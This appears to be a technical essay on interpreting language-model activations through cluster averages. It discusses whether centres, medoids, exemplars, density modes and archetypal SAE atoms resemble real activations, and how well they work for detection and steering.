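Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The second model can recover 60–80% of the activations' variance from the resulting descriptions.

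The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and that claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They also compare the descriptions with the original text.

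These safeguards are all hard to apply to a cluster centre, which has no original text or neighbouring tokens. The tool was trained on individual activations, scaled to unit length, so its training gives no particular reason to expect it to describe an average well, though it would still return fluent text. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well these tools describe cluster averages.

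A description that can be used to rebuild the centre may still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which one pair of models started from sensible descriptions of texts and another from deliberately false ones. After training, the two pairs recovered almost the same share of the variance, 70% and 68%, but only 7.6% of the first pair's claims were plausible, and 0.7% of the second's. The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible.

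This may be because both pairs usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and this token accounts for much of the reconstruction. A version that started from descriptions of the last token alone recovered 67% of the variance. The members of a cluster often end in different tokens, so it is unclear what the tool would give as the last token when describing their centre. A researcher can avoid the problem by describing many members separately and looking for recurring themes. The tool then works on the kind of input it was trained on, and the researcher can check each description against its original text.

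## Can an average that the network never produces still detect or change something?

Averaging removes whatever the members of a cluster don't share, so the centre can be a better detector than any single member. The evidence is less favourable on whether the network processes the centre as it would a real activation.

### How averaging cancels individual variation

In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, each member is the sum of a shared component of length 10 and its own deviation, about 31.6 long. Averaging n randomly chosen members leaves the shared component unchanged. The deviations point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, which leaves a remainder of length √(1,000/n). The cosine between the average and the shared component is therefore

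10 / √(100 + 1,000/n)

| Members averaged | Length of the remainder | Cosine with the shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.995 |

Suppose a detector has to distinguish members of this cluster from activations that scatter just as widely around the origin, and it scores each activation by its component along a chosen direction. Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Using a single member as the direction would already give an AUROC of about 0.98, so averaging could add little. Averaging helps most when the signal is weak. If the shared component had a length of 3 instead of 10, a single member would reach only 0.58, while the mean of 100 members would reach 0.93.

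Averaging only cancels deviations that are unrelated to one another. If half of a cluster's members come from legal contracts, whatever those contracts have in common stays in the average at half strength, however many members the researcher adds in the same proportion. Averaging can also cancel the signal. The activations for the seven weekdays form a circle, and their mean lies near its middle, so the mean might help detect weekdays in general but not tell Monday from Thursday.

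### Region means against real activations

Rumbelow's method stores two vectors for each region, its mean and its exemplar, so she could compare them directly as detectors. She used AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools", and activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Each concept has 144 texts for choosing a detector and 72 for testing it, and half the texts in each set contain the concept.

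She scored a text by the highest cosine between any of its tokens' activations and a region's mean or exemplar. For each concept, she picked the region that best separated the 144 texts and tested only that region on the other 72. The table shows the average AUROC over all concepts for her five dictionaries.

| Regions in the dictionary | Region mean | Exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
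| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The mean did better in every comparison, by between 0.016 and 0.105. The gap is small in both the finest and the coarsest dictionaries. Narrow regions should leave less variation for averaging to cancel, which fits the finest dictionary but not the coarsest, so region size can't be the whole explanation. The exemplar is also a fairly arbitrary member of the region, the activation that happened to start it, and a carefully chosen member might do better.

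A supervised average did slightly better still. The difference of means takes the average activation of the texts with the concept and subtracts the average activation of the texts without it:

v = μ(with) − μ(without)

Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes whatever the two groups have in common, including the large offset that language-model activations share. The resulting direction scored 0.946, the same as a linear classifier trained on the labelled activations. We wouldn't expect a difference between two averages to resemble an activation, but that doesn't seem to matter for detection. Rumbelow's region means scored within 0.009 of this direction, although she used the labels only to choose a region.

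These scores don't show that the model uses the concepts. A classifier given only which words a text contains reached 0.931 on the same benchmark. Much of the task can be solved from vocabulary, so a direction that detects the right words will score well.

### Reading an answer from the nearest average

Averages can also predict what a model is about to say. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, with 62 possible answers. At each layer, Rana averaged the activations at the prompt's last token over all training questions to which the model gave the same answer, right or wrong. For questions about other people, towns and films, Rana then checked how often the average nearest to the question's activations belonged to the answer the model went on to give.

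In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. The other three models showed a similar jump at different depths and peaked at 86–92%. The method got only 6–8% with shuffled answers and 11–18% when it used only the spelling of the question, so most of the information came from the model.

The averages seem to represent the answer rather than the type of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, averages from one type of question, such as people's citizenship, identified the answers to other types 91% of the time at a late layer. Rana also removed the directions that the model uses to output the answers' names, and the share was still 94%. Rana notes that the averages could still encode a plan to say the answer, because a plan formed in the middle of the network may not lie along those output directions.

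To measure distances, Rana kept the 128 directions with the most variance and rescaled them to equal variance, because a few dimensions would otherwise have determined every comparison. The reading also depends only on relative distances. In the earlier example, two groups in 1,000 dimensions have centres 20 apart, and a typical member is 31.6 from its own centre and 37.4 from the other. Picking the nearest centre would identify the right group practically every time, even though neither centre is close to any activation.

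In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, Liu and Arık (2020) had already tried to predict an image classifier's output from clusters alone. They sorted activations from four layers into 15 clusters per layer, using a trained encoder and learned centres instead of plain k-means. For each layer, they predicted an image's class from the classes of the training images in its cluster, then averaged the predictions over the layers. On CIFAR-10, the result matched the network's own prediction for 92% of test images. On CIFAR-100, with labels merged into 20 broad classes, it matched for only 61%. How well clusters can reproduce a network's predictions seems to depend on the task.

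### Moving an activation from one average towards another

Reading an answer from a centre doesn't show that changing the activation would change the answer. Rana tested this on questions that the models had answered wrongly. At one layer at a time, Rana changed the activation h to

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

where c_right is the average for the right answer and c_given the average for the wrong answer that the model gave. At 90% of the network's depth, this made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B give the right answer in 97% of cases, Qwen2.5-7B in 94% and Llama-3.2-1B in 83%. Moves of the same length in random directions often changed the reply, but produced the right answer only 2–4% of the time. Moving towards a randomly chosen third answer also worked, in 82–95% of cases.

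At the depths tested before the jump, moves between averages corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. These moves were shorter because the averages lie closer together in early layers, but length doesn't explain the failure. When Rana enlarged the early moves in Llama-3.2-1B to 44% of the activation's length, they still corrected no more than 4% of answers, the same as random moves of that size. The late moves are large and close to the output, so Rana allows that they might write the answer into the activation directly, bypassing the mechanism that normally produces it.

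Rana shifted activations by the difference between two centres and never replaced an activation with an average. If the original activation is c_given + d, where d is its individual deviation, the moved activation is c_right + d, which keeps all the variation that averaging would have removed. If the activations for both answers scatter in the same way, c_right + d is just as far from the real activations for the right answer as they are from one another. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the difference between two centres as a direction, but it doesn't test how a model would process the centre alone.

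Another way to test a direction is to remove it. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, found the word that mattered most for the model's prediction in each text and took the cluster centre nearest to its activation. They then removed the component along that centre from the vector that represents the whole text:

x′ = x − (x·u)u

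where u is the centre scaled to length 1. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read the text's label from this vector, lost between 4.7% and 46.7% of its accuracy. Both extremes come from the same set of news articles, the larger one with RoBERTa and the smaller one with Llama-2-7B. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on that task and Llama hadn't, which may explain some of the difference. The drop shows how much the probe relied on the direction, and the model itself may rely on it more or less than that.

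### What happens when the centre replaces an activation?

A linear layer's output for the centre is exactly the average of its outputs for the members. Networks also contain nonlinear steps, and for those the two can differ. If f is a smooth function with one input and the members have mean m and a small variance σ², then

average of f(x) ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) σ²

where f″ measures how strongly the function curves at m. The gap grows with both the curvature and the spread of the cluster.

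The gap can be large enough to change a decision. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small circuit to study patching that also illustrates this problem. It takes an activation (a, b, c, d) and computes three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

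If the three units add up to more than zero, the circuit assigns the activation to class A. Two activations belong to this class:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second member, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The members' totals average 0.375, but the total for their mean is 0, so the circuit does not classify the centre of class A as class A. Each member has either a or b at full strength, which is enough to activate a unit, but the mean has both at half strength, which is too weak to activate either unit. Any other point on the line between the two members would give a total above zero.

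Transformers apply another nonlinear step, normalisation, to the activation before most of their computations. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, and a common variant only divides by the root mean square. Both make long and short vectors equally long, apart from a learned scaling that is the same for all of them. Normalisation therefore stretches a centre that averaging has shortened.

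In the 1,000-dimension example, normalisation would stretch the centre from 10 to a member's length of 33.2. Its distance from a typical member would then be

√((33.2 − 10)² + 1,000) ≈ 39.2

The stretched centre's entire length lies along the shared component. Its value in that direction is 33.2, while the members have values of about 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The next layer therefore receives the shared component at more than three times its normal strength, without the variation that usually accompanies it. Distance alone doesn't distinguish the stretched centre from a member, because the members are themselves 44.7 apart.

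This effect depends on how much of the members' length comes from an offset they share. If a shared offset raises the centre's length to 100, the members are about 105 long, and normalisation stretches the centre by only 5%. In layers with a large shared offset, stretching is probably a minor problem compared with the missing variation.

A push of fixed size also changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. A push of length 5 at right angles turns a vector of length 10 by 27°, but one of length 33.2 by only 9°. *Activation plateaus* (2025), a series of experiments on GPT-2 Large, notes that this makes layer normalisation more sensitive when an activation is short.

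The informal Qwen2.5-7B study, in which a language-model judge could tell clusters from decoys, also patched cluster centres into the model. It replaced the activation of the prompt's last token after layer 20 with a point that lay in the centre's direction from the dataset mean, at the same distance from that mean as the original activation. In the 1,000-dimension example, with the dataset mean at the origin, this point would be the stretched centre, at a distance of 39.2 from the members.

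The author gives two examples of patching a cluster's centre into the model. The first cluster mostly contained the token "org" in the import lines of Java programs. After the prompt "import java", the unpatched model continued with the name of a package that begins with "java", and the patched model with one that begins with "org". The second cluster contained full stops at the end of sentences. When the author patched its centre into a sentence that broke off after "was", the model continued with a capital letter, as if a new sentence had started.

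So at least some stretched centres push the model towards the expected output. But two examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and the author reports no comparison with a random direction or with a real member of the cluster. Starting a new sentence is also a coarse effect, which many vectors might produce merely by resembling a full stop more than they resemble "was".

### Plateaus around real activations

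Experiments with artificial activations other than averages suggest that language models can respond to them differently than to real ones. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed the activation of the last token at an early layer of GPT-2 small and measured how far the model's predictions moved. When they started from a real activation and turned it in a random direction, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, a flat stretch they called a plateau. When they started from a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, the predictions changed at once. The network must therefore respond to some structure that the mean and covariance don't capture.

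They propose error correction as the explanation. Under the superposition hypothesis, features outnumber dimensions and so interfere with one another. A network that ignores small amounts of noise spread over many features would cope better with this interference. They caution that there may be simpler explanations, and that GPT-2 could just be behaving strangely on unusual inputs.

If the explanation is right, the effect it describes might even help some centres. In the earlier example with sparse features, the mean has feature A at full strength and 999 others at about 0.009. A network that suppresses faint values would ignore those others and treat the mean as a pure case of A. Normalisation would then raise A to about three times its usual strength, so the network would still work with an activation it never produces.

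The same work also found that the predictions changed sooner when the activation moved towards another real activation than when it moved in a random direction, but this finding has held up less well. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later introduced a better baseline for such comparisons, and Heimersheim now thinks that the choice of baseline may explain much of the original difference. His correction does not affect the finding of plateaus around real activations.

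Artificial activations can also behave realistically in one test and not in another. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, added up SAE dictionary vectors to imitate real activations. Their best version copied how strongly each vector contributes, how often its feature occurs, and how its direction relates to that of the strongest vector. Moving a real activation towards one of these imitations changed the late layers in almost the same way as moving it towards another real activation. But adding noise to an imitation changed the late layers sooner than adding noise to a real activation did. Cruder imitations, which ignored how the directions relate to one another, had the weakest plateaus (regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the late layers).

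The most direct evidence on averages comes from lines between two activations, since the midpoint is the mean of a two-member cluster. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's in 50 steps. For prompts with different meanings or continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed almost constant, changed abruptly, then stayed almost constant again. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate.

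The researchers conclude that the activation space contains large stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. Averaging two activations from the same region should therefore cause no problems. The average of two activations from different regions is likely to fall near the boundary between two continuations rather than produce a blend of them, and small changes near the boundary have the largest effect on the output.

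The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models, and randomly initialised models had none. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. They studied models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it is an open question whether the pattern continues in much larger ones.

In *Activation plateaus*, each additional layer between the change and the measurement flattened the plateaus further and sharpened the boundary. Holding the outputs of the attention blocks constant had little effect, but doing the same for the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation, so the stretching of short vectors by normalisation can't be the only cause. That version had normalisation before it was retrained, though, and could have kept some of what it learned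 then.

Thus, more steps push a centre towards one region or another when it is patched in at an early layer than when it is patched in near the output. This fits the weekday experiments by Gupta and colleagues, in which the output changed in jumps after early interventions and smoothly after late ones. None of these studies tested the mean of a large cluster, so it is unclear how often such a mean lies inside a stable region rather than near a boundary.

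### When does an unrealistic activation do harm?

Many standard experiments put a network into states it doesn't reach on its own. Grant and colleagues measured this for three methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation to swap between two inputs. With all three, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

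Such a difference can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the result is the same as without v. A difference is also harmless if later layers only use the sign of a value and the sign stays the same. A centre can benefit from this as well. If its members vary only in ways that the later layers ignore, averaging removes nothing that those layers need.

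Grant and colleagues call a difference pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays silent on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Their four-number circuit shows how a difference of means can do this. Class B has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both give a total of 0. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the members of class B gives:

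| Activation after the change | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both now count as class A, but in the first row the whole total comes from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation of either class. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the patch's apparent success that the circuit normally recognises class A in this way.

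Class A varies in its first two numbers and class B in its fourth. Rana's formula adds the deviation of one group to the mean of another. This gives a realistic activation only if both groups vary in the same way, so the result here is unrealistic.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move each patched activation to the nearest point of class A's convex hull, which is the line between its two members. The total drops to 0, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from the unnatural part. But in both rows the nearest point is the mean of class A, which gives a total of 0 anyway. The check also cancels the effect in the second row, where no hidden unit was active. The first row on its own still proves their point about hidden pathways, but moving a patched activation into the convex hull can itself introduce an averaging artefact.

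A hidden pathway may also cause trouble only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context signal. The first patched activation is classified as A while the signal is below 0.75, and as the third class above that. Natural activations do not switch at any signal value below 1. Tests that used only signals below 0.75 would therefore miss the patched activation's switch.

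Grant and colleagues also try a remedy: while DAS learns which part of an activation to swap, an added penalty pulls each altered activation towards the mean of real activations with the intended properties. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty made the altered activations more natural without reducing the method's accuracy. They warn that this lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't exclude them. The penalty could backfire in their toy circuit, because the mean would be the one point between the two members that the circuit fails to recognise.

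Distance from real activations is a poor warning sign that an intervention works through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew exactly which interventions depended on them. They then tried to use distance to the nearest real activation to identify which of the interventions that gave the right answer worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the AUROC was only 0.21–0.46, worse than guessing, because these interventions tended to lie closer to real activations than those that worked through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can tip a decision through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

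They therefore looked at the later layers. Their test repeats the intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.2% of successful difference-of-means patches relied heavily on units outside their normal range. This supports using averages for the tasks in the study, which also included matching verbs to singular and plural nouns.

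However, the test may well miss unnatural averages. It detected 80–94% of the planted cases in which single units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Averaging tends to produce such combinations. In the rectangle from the first section, for example, the mean (2, 1) lies within the range of both coordinates but isn't one of the corners.

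One advantage of differences of means over more elaborate methods is that nobody tunes them to produce a particular output. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that were visible in single units, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Optimising for the right answer selects whichever pathway produces it most easily. A difference of means can still hit a hidden pathway, as in the toy circuit, but only by accident.

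### Which claims do these results support?

Rumbelow's detection scores and Rana's readings support using averages to recognise when a text contains a certain concept or a model is about to give a certain answer. Rana's moves between averages also support using averages to control the output, because random moves of equal length failed. The two Qwen2.5-7B examples are only weak evidence of such control. To claim that the model normally works this way, a researcher would also have to rule out hidden pathways, but this matters much less to someone who only wants to change the output.

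These results don't show that a centre resembles anything the network produces. In the toy circuit, the difference of means moves both members of class B into class A, even though the mean of class A isn't in class A. A centre can therefore supply a direction that works without being a valid example of its class. Patching in the centre itself and getting the right output wouldn't show that it resembles a real activation either, because the centre may lack variation that the later layers ignore.

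## What can replace the average when a real pattern is wanted?

The simplest replacement for a cluster's average is one of its members, which is a real activation by definition. Other methods average only activations that lie close together, or keep the cluster's average and also describe how the members vary around it. Only some of these methods return an activation the network has produced, and each has drawbacks that the mean doesn't.

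### Medoids

The medoid of a cluster is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. In the rectangle from the first section, all four corners tie, so any of them can be the medoid.

Finding the medoid of an existing cluster is easier than the definition suggests. If a member deviates from the mean by d, its average squared distance to all members is

‖d‖² + S

The spread S is the same for every member, so under squared distance the medoid is the member closest to the mean. Similarly, for unit-length activations compared by cosine, the medoid is the member with the highest cosine to the centre. After running k-means, a researcher can therefore find each cluster's medoid by comparing every member with its centre once.

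The formula also shows how well a medoid summarises its cluster. If the cluster in 1,000 dimensions has 1,000 members, the member closest to the mean is still about 29.3 away from it, compared with 31.6 for a typical member.

| Vector used to represent the cluster | Average squared distance to the members |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1,000 |
| Medoid | about 1,860 |
| Randomly chosen member | 2,000 |

The medoid is only slightly better than a random choice here. Its logit-lens word list would describe a real activation, but most of that activation's length comes from its own deviation from the mean, not from what the cluster shares. Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán also object that single data points are often too noisy to represent their neighbourhood. In a tight cluster, the mean and the medoid are nearly the same, so the choice between them hardly matters.

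K-medoids uses medoids as centres from the start. It looks for the k data points that minimise the total distance from every point to its nearest medoid. The distance can be any measure of dissimilarity, including cosine distance. No known algorithm finds the best k medoids efficiently in every case, so researchers use approximate methods. A common one, Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), works as follows:

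1. Start with the medoid of the whole dataset.
2. Add the data point that lowers the total distance most, and repeat until there are k medoids.
3. Try replacing each medoid with each of the other points, and make the replacement that lowers the total most.
4. Repeat step 3 until no replacement helps.

Each search compares every point with every other point. A dataset of 100,000 activations has about 5 billion pairs, and the 100 million activations that Shafran and colleagues used have about 5 quadrillion. K-means compares each activation only with the k centres.

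Tiwari, Mayclin and colleagues (2020), in *BanditPAM*, reduce this computation by estimating the totals. Their algorithm measures the distances from all candidates to a random batch of 100 points and works out a margin of error for each candidate's average distance. It drops candidates that are almost certainly worse than the best one, then draws another batch for the rest. If several candidates remain too close to separate, it calculates their average distances exactly.

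Under assumptions that often hold in practice, the number of distances calculated per search grows in proportion to n log n instead of n². The algorithm returns the same medoids as PAM with high probability. In the experiments, it needed up to 200 times fewer distance calculations and ran up to four times faster than the best earlier implementation. *BanditPAM++* (2023) describes a version that is more than ten times faster than BanditPAM in some cases.

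BanditPAM uses its first batch to estimate how much each candidate's distances vary, and massive activations could make that estimate too low. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur mostly at the first token of a text. If every text has 128 tokens, about 46% of random batches of 100 tokens contain no first token. An estimate from such a batch could lead the algorithm to drop a good candidate too early. Researchers can avoid this by removing first tokens before clustering.

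Another way to find a central member is to count how often each member appears among the nearest neighbours of the others. Tomašev, Radovanović and colleagues found that points with high counts, called hubs, can serve as cluster prototypes in high-dimensional data. The formula for the medoid helps explain this, because a member close to the mean is also closer than average to the other members. In the example with 1,000 members, the medoid is among the ten nearest neighbours of about a quarter of the others, while the average member is among the ten nearest neighbours of only 1%. A hub is a real activation, but like the medoid it has a large deviation of its own.

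### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow designed Exemplar Partitioning to build a dictionary of real activations in one pass over a large dataset. It has five steps:

1. **Estimate the common offset.** Average the directions of a sample of activations, and give the result the average length that the activations have along that direction.
2. **Centre and rescale.** Subtract this offset from every activation and scale the result to length 1.
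3. **Set the threshold.** Measure the cosine distances between pairs of sampled activations and take the p-th percentile. With p = 1, the closest 1% of pairs lie within the threshold.
4. **Assign or create.** Compare each new activation with the existing exemplars. If the nearest one is within the threshold, the activation joins its region. Otherwise, the activation becomes a new exemplar.
5. **Stop.** End the process when a whole batch produces no new exemplar. For the published dictionaries, a batch contains 16,384 activations.

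Rumbelow uses fixed exemplars in step 4 to avoid unrealistic averages and drifting running means. Every cluster member was within the threshold of its exemplar when it joined, and any two exemplars are further apart than the threshold.

Each exemplar also comes with the text that produced it, which a mean doesn't have. Rumbelow used these texts to compare an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. She took the prompt behind a Gemma exemplar, found the Llama region that contained the same prompt, and then traced that region's exemplar prompt back to Gemma. Among regions that contained only harmful prompts, 25 of 37 led back to where they started, compared with an average of 2.9 when she paired the prompts at random.

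The method also needs about a thousandth of the tokens that comparable SAEs need for training. In one reconstruction test, using exemplars instead of means reduced accuracy relatively little. With 203 regions, Rumbelow approximated each activation by a suitably scaled copy of its nearest exemplar, which explained 50% of the variance, compared with 53% for region means. The means were also better concept detectors.

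However, a real exemplar may have little in common with the other members of its region. The threshold is relative, so even the closest 1% of pairs can be far apart. If activations were spread evenly across all directions of a 1,000-dimensional space, the threshold at p = 1 would be about 86°, and most members would be almost perpendicular to their exemplar. Researchers should therefore report the threshold as an angle as well as a percentile.

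The number of regions isn't a count of distinct patterns either. In that evenly scattered cloud, which has no groups, the process would create roughly 900 regions before it stopped. Comparing region counts at a fixed threshold is more informative. For example, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow needed 42 regions for code, 62 for mathematics and 73 for chat.

The stopping rule can miss rare patterns. If a pattern occurs once in 100,000 activations, a batch of 16,384 has about an 85% chance of not containing it. Rumbelow notes that later inputs may still need new regions, and she did not test a longer stopping window.

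The most serious weakness is that the regions depend on the order of the data, because the first activation in an area becomes its exemplar. Rumbelow rebuilt dictionaries with the data in five different orders and matched their regions. The average cosine between matched region means was only 0.80–0.83 even in the fifth of regions that her score ranked as most reliable, and about 0.6 in the lowest fifth. Small, dense regions are more stable, since any member would make a similar exemplar. A second pass over the data could replace each exemplar with the medoid of its region, but the boundaries between regions would still depend on the original order.

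### Density modes

K-modes, the algorithm that produced cleaner digits than k-means, finds the densest part of a cluster by putting a bell-shaped bump of width σ on every member and adding up the bumps. The centre c then climbs to a peak of this sum by repeating the following step:

c ← Σ wₙxₙ, with wₙ proportional to exp(−‖c − xₙ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights wₙ add up to 1, so every step still computes an average, but members much further than σ from the current centre have almost no weight. With the rotated images of the digit 1, the algorithm averages mainly images with similar rotations, and the result looks like a 1.

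The choice of σ determines how local the average is. With a very large σ, all members have nearly equal weight and K-modes becomes k-means. With a very small σ, the centre settles on a data point, and the method becomes a form of k-medoids. We can calculate what happens in between for activations spread evenly around a circle of radius 1:

| Width σ | Distance of the K-modes centre from the middle of the circle |
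|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.71 or more | 0 |

The ordinary mean is at 0, in the empty middle of the circle. A K-modes centre with a width of 0.3 comes within 0.05 of real activations, but its position around the circle is arbitrary because the density is the same in every direction.

K-modes assigns each point to the nearest centre, as k-means does, so it can't follow a long, curved cluster. Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán's Laplacian K-modes removes this limitation by allowing points to belong partly to several clusters and encouraging neighbours to have similar memberships. It minimises

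(λ/2) Σ wₘₙ‖zₘ − zₙ‖² − Σ zₙₖ exp(−‖xₙ − cₖ‖² / 2σ²)

Here zₙₖ is the share of point n that belongs to cluster k, and zₙ is the list of its shares, which are never negative and add up to 1. In the simplest version, the weight wₘₙ is 1 if two points are near neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum multiplied by λ grows when neighbours have different shares. The remaining sum grows when points lie close to the centres of their clusters, which lowers the total. The algorithm alternates between updating the shares and moving the centres towards higher density.

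Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán used Laplacian K-modes to recover all five spirals in an artificial dataset of interleaved spirals, with one centre on each. On the handwritten digits, the Laplacian K-modes clustering shown in their paper matched the true labels 70.5% of the time, compared with 56% for K-modes. K-modes represented some digits several times and others not at all, while Laplacian K-modes covered more of the digits.

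The researchers argue that their centres represent the digits better than individual images do, because a local average removes stray pen strokes while keeping the shape. Even if they are right, each centre is an image that nobody wrote. A reader can look at an averaged image and see whether the average removed too much, but this is much harder to judge for activations.

A local average also needs members that are close to one another, and high-dimensional clusters may not have any. In the cluster with 1,000 members in 1,000 dimensions, a typical member's nearest neighbours are more than 40 away. If σ is below about 10, each member is a separate density peak, so the K-modes centre is almost identical to one activation. Above about 10, the combined weight of the other members pulls the centre almost all the way to the ordinary mean. Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán suggest setting σ to the average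 distance to the seventh-nearest neighbour, which is about 43 here, so K-modes would return nearly the same centre as k-means.

K-modes works for rotated digits because the images vary mainly in one way. For activations, it should help most in clusters whose members vary along a few directions. Each step takes about as much computation as a k-means step, so a researcher can try several values of σ and check how far each centre is from its nearest members.

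### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Fel and colleagues found that retraining the same SAE with a different random seed could produce a very different dictionary, and that many atoms pointed away from any real activation. Their archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

Learning a weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical. Fel and colleagues therefore first reduce the activations to 32,000 k-means centres and build the atoms from those. They also allow a small correction. The dictionary of this relaxed version, called RA-SAE, is

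D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is a k-means centre, and each row of W contains the weights for one atom. The parameter δ limits the size of the correction, Λ. Training changes W and Λ but leaves the centres fixed. The rest of the SAE works as usual.

To measure how close the atoms are to real data, the paper's appendix defines an out-of-distribution score:

score = 1 − average over all atoms of (highest cosine between the atom and any real activation)

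A score of 0 means that every atom points in the same direction as some activation. Fel and colleagues compared RA-SAE with a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights for each activation. Both had dictionaries of 2,000 atoms for the image network DINOv2.

| Measure | TopK SAE | RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is closer to real data) | 0.551 | 0.060 |
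| Stability between training runs (1 is identical) | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Cosine between the two most similar atoms | 0.728 | 0.973 |

RA-SAE's atoms are much closer to real activations and much more reproducible, with almost no loss in reconstruction. RA-SAE's score of 0.060 corresponds to an angle of about 20° between an atom and its nearest activation, compared with about 63° for the TopK SAE. One disadvantage, shown in the last row, is that at least two RA-SAE atoms are nearly identical.

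Every average of the data lies in the data's convex hull, so confining an atom to the hull does not prevent averaging artefacts. The low score therefore does not follow from the constraint on the atoms. RA-SAE's atoms may even leave the hull slightly because of the correction Λ.

The cluster centres used to build the atoms are also averages. Fel and colleagues used more than 250 million DINOv2 activations and 32,000 centres, so each centre is the mean of about 7,800 activations on average. Even an atom that puts all its weight on one centre is the mean of thousands of activations, and an atom that combines several centres is a weighted average of those means.

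Fel and colleagues prove a limit on the score, but it doesn't cover atoms built from k-means centres, which may themselves be far from any activation. Their proof assumes that an atom combines mutually perpendicular, unit-length real activations. If the largest weight is w, the atom's score is then at most 1 − w. With 90% of the weight on one activation, the score is at most 0.1. With equal weights on ten activations, the limit is 0.9 and the actual score is about 0.68.

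The measured score of 0.060 is therefore better evidence that RA-SAE's atoms resemble real activations than the constraint is, but it only measures direction. In the 1,000-dimension example with a centre of length 100, the mean has a cosine of 0.95 with a typical member. It would score 0.05 or less, slightly better than RA-SAE, despite lying about 30 units from the nearest members of the cluster. Fel and colleagues standardised the DINOv2 activations first, which removes an offset shared by the whole dataset but not one shared only within a single cluster.

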